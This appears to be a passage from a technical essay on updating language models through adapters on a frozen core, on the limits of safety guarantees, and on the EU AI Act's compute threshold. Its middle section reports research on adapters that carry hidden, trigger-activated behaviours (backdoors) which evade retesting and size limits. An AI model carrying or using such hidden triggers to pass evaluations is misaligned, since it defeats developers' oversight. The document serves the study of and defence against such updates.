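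When an edit changes something other than a fact, nobody can derive its right scope from logic. Mitchell and colleagues also edited a chat model's opinions, for example to make it positive about vaccines, and counted every other topic on their list as off-target. If flu shots were a separate entry on that list, a more positive answer about flu shots would count as an error.

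## What a frozen core does guarantee

Gates, projections and penalties protect off-target outputs only as well as their classifier or reference set allows. Freezing the core provides a few guarantees that depend on neither. These guarantees hold for any core and have short proofs, but each covers only part of what a developer would want to know after an update.

### Removing an update

If the developer keeps the core weights $\theta_0$ and the update in separate files, running the model without the update gives exactly the original function $f_{\theta_0}$, because the computation uses the same numbers as before. (Hardware and batching can cause tiny rounding differences, but they do so in the original model too.)

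Merging an update into the core weights removes this guarantee. A computer rounds each entry of $W + BA$ to the precision of its number format, so subtracting $BA$ later returns $W$ only approximately. With three significant digits, a weight of 0.123 plus an update of 4.56 becomes 4.68, and subtracting 4.56 leaves 0.12. A developer who merges updates therefore needs to keep a copy of $W$ to restore it exactly.

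With several unmerged updates, the order of removal matters. Suppose the first adapter raises a token's logit by 3, and the developer trains a second one on top that lowers it by 3 to correct the mistake. Removing the second adapter returns the model to a state the developer has already tested. Removing only the first leaves the logit 3 below its original value, in a combination nobody has tested.

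Removing an update also does not undo the outputs the model has already produced. Suppose an update causes a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, the service handles a million requests a day, and nobody notices for 30 days. Removing the update ends the fault immediately, but about 3,000 people already have a dangerous answer. Software agents may also have sent messages, changed files or saved notes that they will read again. The restored model computes the original function, but its inputs may now include material that the faulty version wrote. If developers trained another model on the faulty version's outputs, that model may have picked up the fault, as happened when models were trained on number sequences generated by a misaligned model.

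### Inputs where the update adds nothing

Suppose that on some input the trainable part contributes zero everywhere it enters the network. The first layer then outputs the same vectors as in the original model, so the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on through every later layer. The updated model's output on that input therefore equals the original's exactly, however large the update is.

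A model with a frozen core gives the same output as the original on any input where the added or edited parameters contribute exactly zero at every token position in every adapted layer. Gates and sparse memory layers rely on this, and they lose the guarantee when an input opens the gate by mistake or reads an edited slot. An ordinary low-rank adapter almost never meets the condition. A rank-1 adapter $ba^\top$ adds $b\,(a\cdot u)$ to the layer's output, where $u$ is the vector entering the layer, so it adds nothing only if $u$ is exactly perpendicular to $a$. At width 4096, the vectors perpendicular to $a$ form a 4,095-dimensional subspace, but a vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of lying in it. If $a$ and $u$ have length 1, $a\cdot u$ is typically around 1/64, which is small but not zero.

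In a language model, the condition must also hold for every token of the answer. If the gate is set separately for each token and opens at the 200th, everything after that point can differ. Setting the gate once per request avoids this problem.

Exact equality can save a lot of retesting. The developer can run just the gate over an old set of 10,000 test prompts. If the gate opens on 300 of them, the other 9,700 results still hold, and only the 300 need repeating. The old set probably includes few prompts about the subject of the update, though, so the developer also needs new prompts on that subject.

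### What an update's capacity limits

An update of $b$ bits can select among at most $2^b$ functions, because there are only $2^b$ files of that length and a fixed procedure turns each into one model. The developer has to choose the core and the procedure beforehand, or information about the task could enter through them.

A frozen core limits the new information in an update to what the adapter can hold. A rank-1 adapter on a 4096 × 4096 matrix has 8,192 numbers, which take up 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each. The core plus this adapter can therefore reproduce almost none of the $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible one-megabyte files. Similarly, the amount a prompt can memorize grows at most linearly with its length. Such a limit might be useful to a company that trains on confidential records, but 16 kilobytes can still store about 2,400 sixteen-digit card numbers, and most adapters cover many matrices.

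Capacity does not limit which existing behaviors an update can bring out. If the core can already both refuse a request and comply with it, choosing between the two takes one bit. Selecting one of the four tasks in the small transformer that Petrov and colleagues trained takes two. The rank-1 adapter has 131,072 bits, and even the 13-number update that improved a model's math has 208. The number of bits limits how many functions an update can reach but does not identify them, so a developer cannot use it to rule out a particular harmful behavior if the update has room for even one useful change.

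### Bounds from the size of the change

Another approach is to keep the added numbers small and prove that the outputs can't change much. Suppose an update changes the vectors entering the first of 32 layers by at most $\delta$, and each layer can at most double a difference between its inputs. The final vectors then differ by at most

$$2^{32}\,\delta \approx 4.3 \text{ billion} \times \delta.$$

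Doubling is a modest assumption, because a layer with a residual connection computes $x + F(x)$, which can double a difference if $F$ preserves its size. To keep the final change below 0.1, the developer would need $\delta$ below about $2\times10^{-11}$. Rounding activations near 1 to 16 bits causes much larger changes, so by this standard the developer couldn't certify a rounded copy of the same model.

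The known bounds for attention are much worse. As Meyer and colleagues explain, no finite amplification factor holds for inputs of every size, so each bound assumes that the input vectors have length at most $r$. For a single head and $n$ input vectors, a bound by Castin and coauthors is

$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2 r^4(4n+1)+n}, \qquad A = W_K^\top W_Q.$$

If both matrices have norm 1, $r = 30$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this comes to about 99,000 instead of 2. Over 32 layers the factor would be about $10^{160}$. A second bound doesn't depend on the number of vectors, but it contains the factor $e^{2\|A\|r^2}$, which is $e^{1800}$ here. These results hold for any core that meets the conditions, and they almost certainly overstate what happens on typical inputs. But bounds this large don't rule out any output, so they guarantee nothing useful.

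A norm bound is informative if the update acts directly on the logits. If the update changes each logit by at most $c$, every token's probability changes by a factor between $e^{-2c}$ and $e^{2c}$. With $c = 0.01$, that is at most about 2% in either direction on any input. But the output-bias edit that raised a correct answer from 1% to 60% needed a change of 5, and with $c = 5$ the bound allows a factor of about 22,000. The same bound applies to every input, so it can't rule out large spillover without also ruling out a large intended change.

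### Reading the difference

A frozen core makes an update easier to examine. A developer can use a checksum to confirm that the deployed core is the one the evaluators tested, keep every past update in little storage, and compare two updates number by number. A single rank-1 adapter responds to the direction $a$ in the activations and adds the direction $b$. The effect of $b$ on the answers depends on the frozen layers above, so a developer can't determine the change in behavior from these vectors alone.

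In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe weight differences in words. They made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which caused a model to bring up one topic, such as the NBA, but only when the user's message started with a secret code. They then trained a rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100. With this adapter added, a modified model was supposed to name its hidden topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?"

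In a second task, each rank-8 adapter had learned from 100 invented news stories based on the same headline, and the describing adapter had to recover the headline, which the stories didn't contain. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The scores for Qwen3-4B were:

| Method | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Describing adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Describing adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
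| Asking the modified model directly | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Asking the modified model 20 ordinary questions barely revealed the hidden topic (1.38). On the kind of difference it was trained for, the describing adapter found what those questions missed, and it also did well with triggers it had never seen, such as an invisible character at a random place in the message (4.58).

The table also shows that each describing adapter was close to useless on the other kind of difference, which is the main limit. Goel and colleagues attribute this to training data that was too small and too uniform. They also trained the method to report the three-digit trigger instead of the topic, and it got none of the 100 test cases right in any of the five models. A developer could therefore learn that an update makes the model talk about basketball without learning what triggers it. Each difference was synthetic and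 contained a single change, whereas a real update can change many things at once.

The describing adapter may also interfere with the update it describes, and it has no access to the original model for comparison. Even a good description therefore only suggests what to investigate, and one that mentions nothing alarming is weak evidence that the update is harmless.

The adapter did not need updates to be small. Though trained on rank-1 differences, it also described higher-rank ones accurately, and it worked well on full fine-tuning in Gemma3-4B, though less well in Qwen3-4B. Specifying the hidden behavior means picking one of 4,760 topics and one of 1,000 codes, which takes only about 22 bits, so limiting an update's size would not keep out a behavior like this.

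### Whether earlier safety tests still apply

Developers test a model extensively before release and would like to rely on those results after a small update. In *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) make a serious argument that they often can, for software that models physical systems such as vehicles and power grids. They argue that retraining one shared model for new conditions can affect every condition it handles, so developers may need to redo much of their earlier testing. They propose replacing the shared model with a library of small ones, such as one for braking on dry roads and another for slippery roads. Each is frozen after validation and comes with a declared domain and an error limit.

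To handle new conditions, the developer adds a model without retraining the old ones. Test results for the old models still hold for them, so the developer can concentrate on the new model and on how the system combines them all. A separate monitor checks for conditions that no model in the library covers. This is probably the strongest argument for reusing old evidence, because it explains why an old result should still hold on its own domain. The argument applies fairly well to language models with a reliable gate.

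It fits an ungated adapter badly, because an adapter that runs on every input changes one shared model, which Spotorno and colleagues want to avoid. They say that freezing prevents a model from forgetting, but that the rule that selects or blends the models can still fail, as can shared sensors and hardware. They would therefore rerun the tests of the selection rule and the monitor after every addition. They present an architecture and an argument, and leave empirical validation as a separate task.

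In their formula, the system's output is a weighted average of the models' outputs, which is why the selection rule matters so much. Suppose two frozen models predict 10 and 20 with weights 0.7 and 0.3, so the system predicts 13. A new model that predicts 40 and takes half the weight moves the prediction to 26.5, although neither old model has changed. A prefix has the same effect on a frozen attention head.

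If every model's output is guaranteed to lie in the same convex set, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members, the blended output will lie in it too. For example, if every model predicts a value between 0 and 30, their average is also between 0 and 30, and adding another model that respects those limits can't break them. For language models, this guarantee holds for a single token but not for whole answers. Suppose a harmful answer has two tokens. Model 1 always produces the first but never follows it with the second, and model 2 never produces the first but would always follow it with the second. Neither can give the harmful answer, but a system that averages their next-token probabilities equally gives it a quarter of the time.

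For ungated updates, a developer can work out how far an old result carries over. If the average total variation between the old and new answers on the test prompts is $\epsilon$, the rate of unsafe answers can rise by at most that much:

$$\text{new failure rate} \le \text{old failure rate} + \epsilon.$$

This bound gives a precise meaning to the claim that tests "largely" remain valid, but it is much more helpful for common failures than for the rare ones that safety tests often measure. Suppose the original model gave unsafe answers to 0.1% of the test prompts and $\epsilon$ is 0.02. An average change of 2 percentage points allows the failure rate to rise to 2.1%, which is 21 times the original rate. To guarantee a rate below 0.2%, the developer would need $\epsilon$ below 0.001.

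Measuring $\epsilon$ also requires running the updated model on the test prompts, though nobody has to grade the answers. The result applies only to prompts like those in the test. There is little reason to assume that $\epsilon$ is tiny without checking, since a single rank-1 adapter has made models broadly misaligned. For an update from an untrusted source, rerunning the old tests may not be enough, because a model with a behavior hidden behind a trigger can pass all of them.

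Some 2026 research on learning over a frozen core includes retesting. Examples are the robot controllers that add a slot for each experience and the systems in *Harness Continual Learning*. It is unclear how far commercial products do the same.

### The European Union's compute threshold

Regulators face a related question when someone modifies another company's model. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them, and providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them and reduce the risks. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the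 original model's training compute.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for others. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly and to use a lot of new data. It chose a relative threshold because the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model counts as having it too, and the modifier has the full duties to assess it.

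Few small updates come near this threshold. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, training a 32-billion-parameter model for one pass over 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about $6\times10^{17}$ operations, almost 60,000 times less than a third of $10^{23}$. The insecure-code experiments used about that many examples. Freezing the core reduces the compute only modestly, because every example still passes through all the layers. The criterion therefore doesn't distinguish a frozen core from a trainable one, and an update can cause broad misalignment while using a tiny fraction of the threshold.

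The Commission intends most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold. Its *General FAQ* says the high threshold supports innovation by sparing most developers the provider obligations. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who has to file documents, but falling below it is weak evidence that a modified model is still safe. The guidelines leave some room for other evidence. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, notes that the Commission assesses a significant change case by case, so a small update with a large effect could arguably qualify. The FAQ is narrower and says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third of the compute. It also says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

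The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. According to *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, further training by the original provider never creates a new model, whether it happens before or after release. For models with systemic risk, however, the guidelines require the provider to assess and reduce risks continuously for as long as the model is in use, so old tests aren't enough. This still applies to a provider that leaves the core frozen and adds an adapter every week. When a model is fine-tuned through an API, it is less clear who counts as the modifier, and the Commission says control over the weights may help decide.

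According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, includes lighter evaluations at set trigger points, a full risk assessment before release, monitoring afterward, and another assessment before the developer updates its report on the model. Signatories must normally also use independent evaluators. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki describes an exemption for a model that its developer can show to be "similarly safe" to one that already complies, judged partly by benchmark performance. Benchmark scores are poor evidence that a small update has left a tested model's behavior unchanged, though such an update looks like an obvious candidate for this exemption.

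The Commission wrote in 2025 that its approach might change as technology and the market evolve. In May 2026, its page for the guidelines still listed only the July 2025 version. According to the FAQ, the Commission enforces the obligations, including through fines, from 2 August 2026.

A report from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, considers two ways to judge whether a modified model is a new one. Regulators could compare the two models' capabilities or their answers to the same questions, or they could rely on proxies such as compute and the amount of training data. The report acknowledges that a threshold for behavioral change is hard to set and recommends studying how well the proxies predict such change. The experiments with rank-1 adapters and 13-number updates suggest that compute will be a poor predictor for small updates. Comparing the models directly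 would detect more changes, but only on the questions the regulator thinks to ask.
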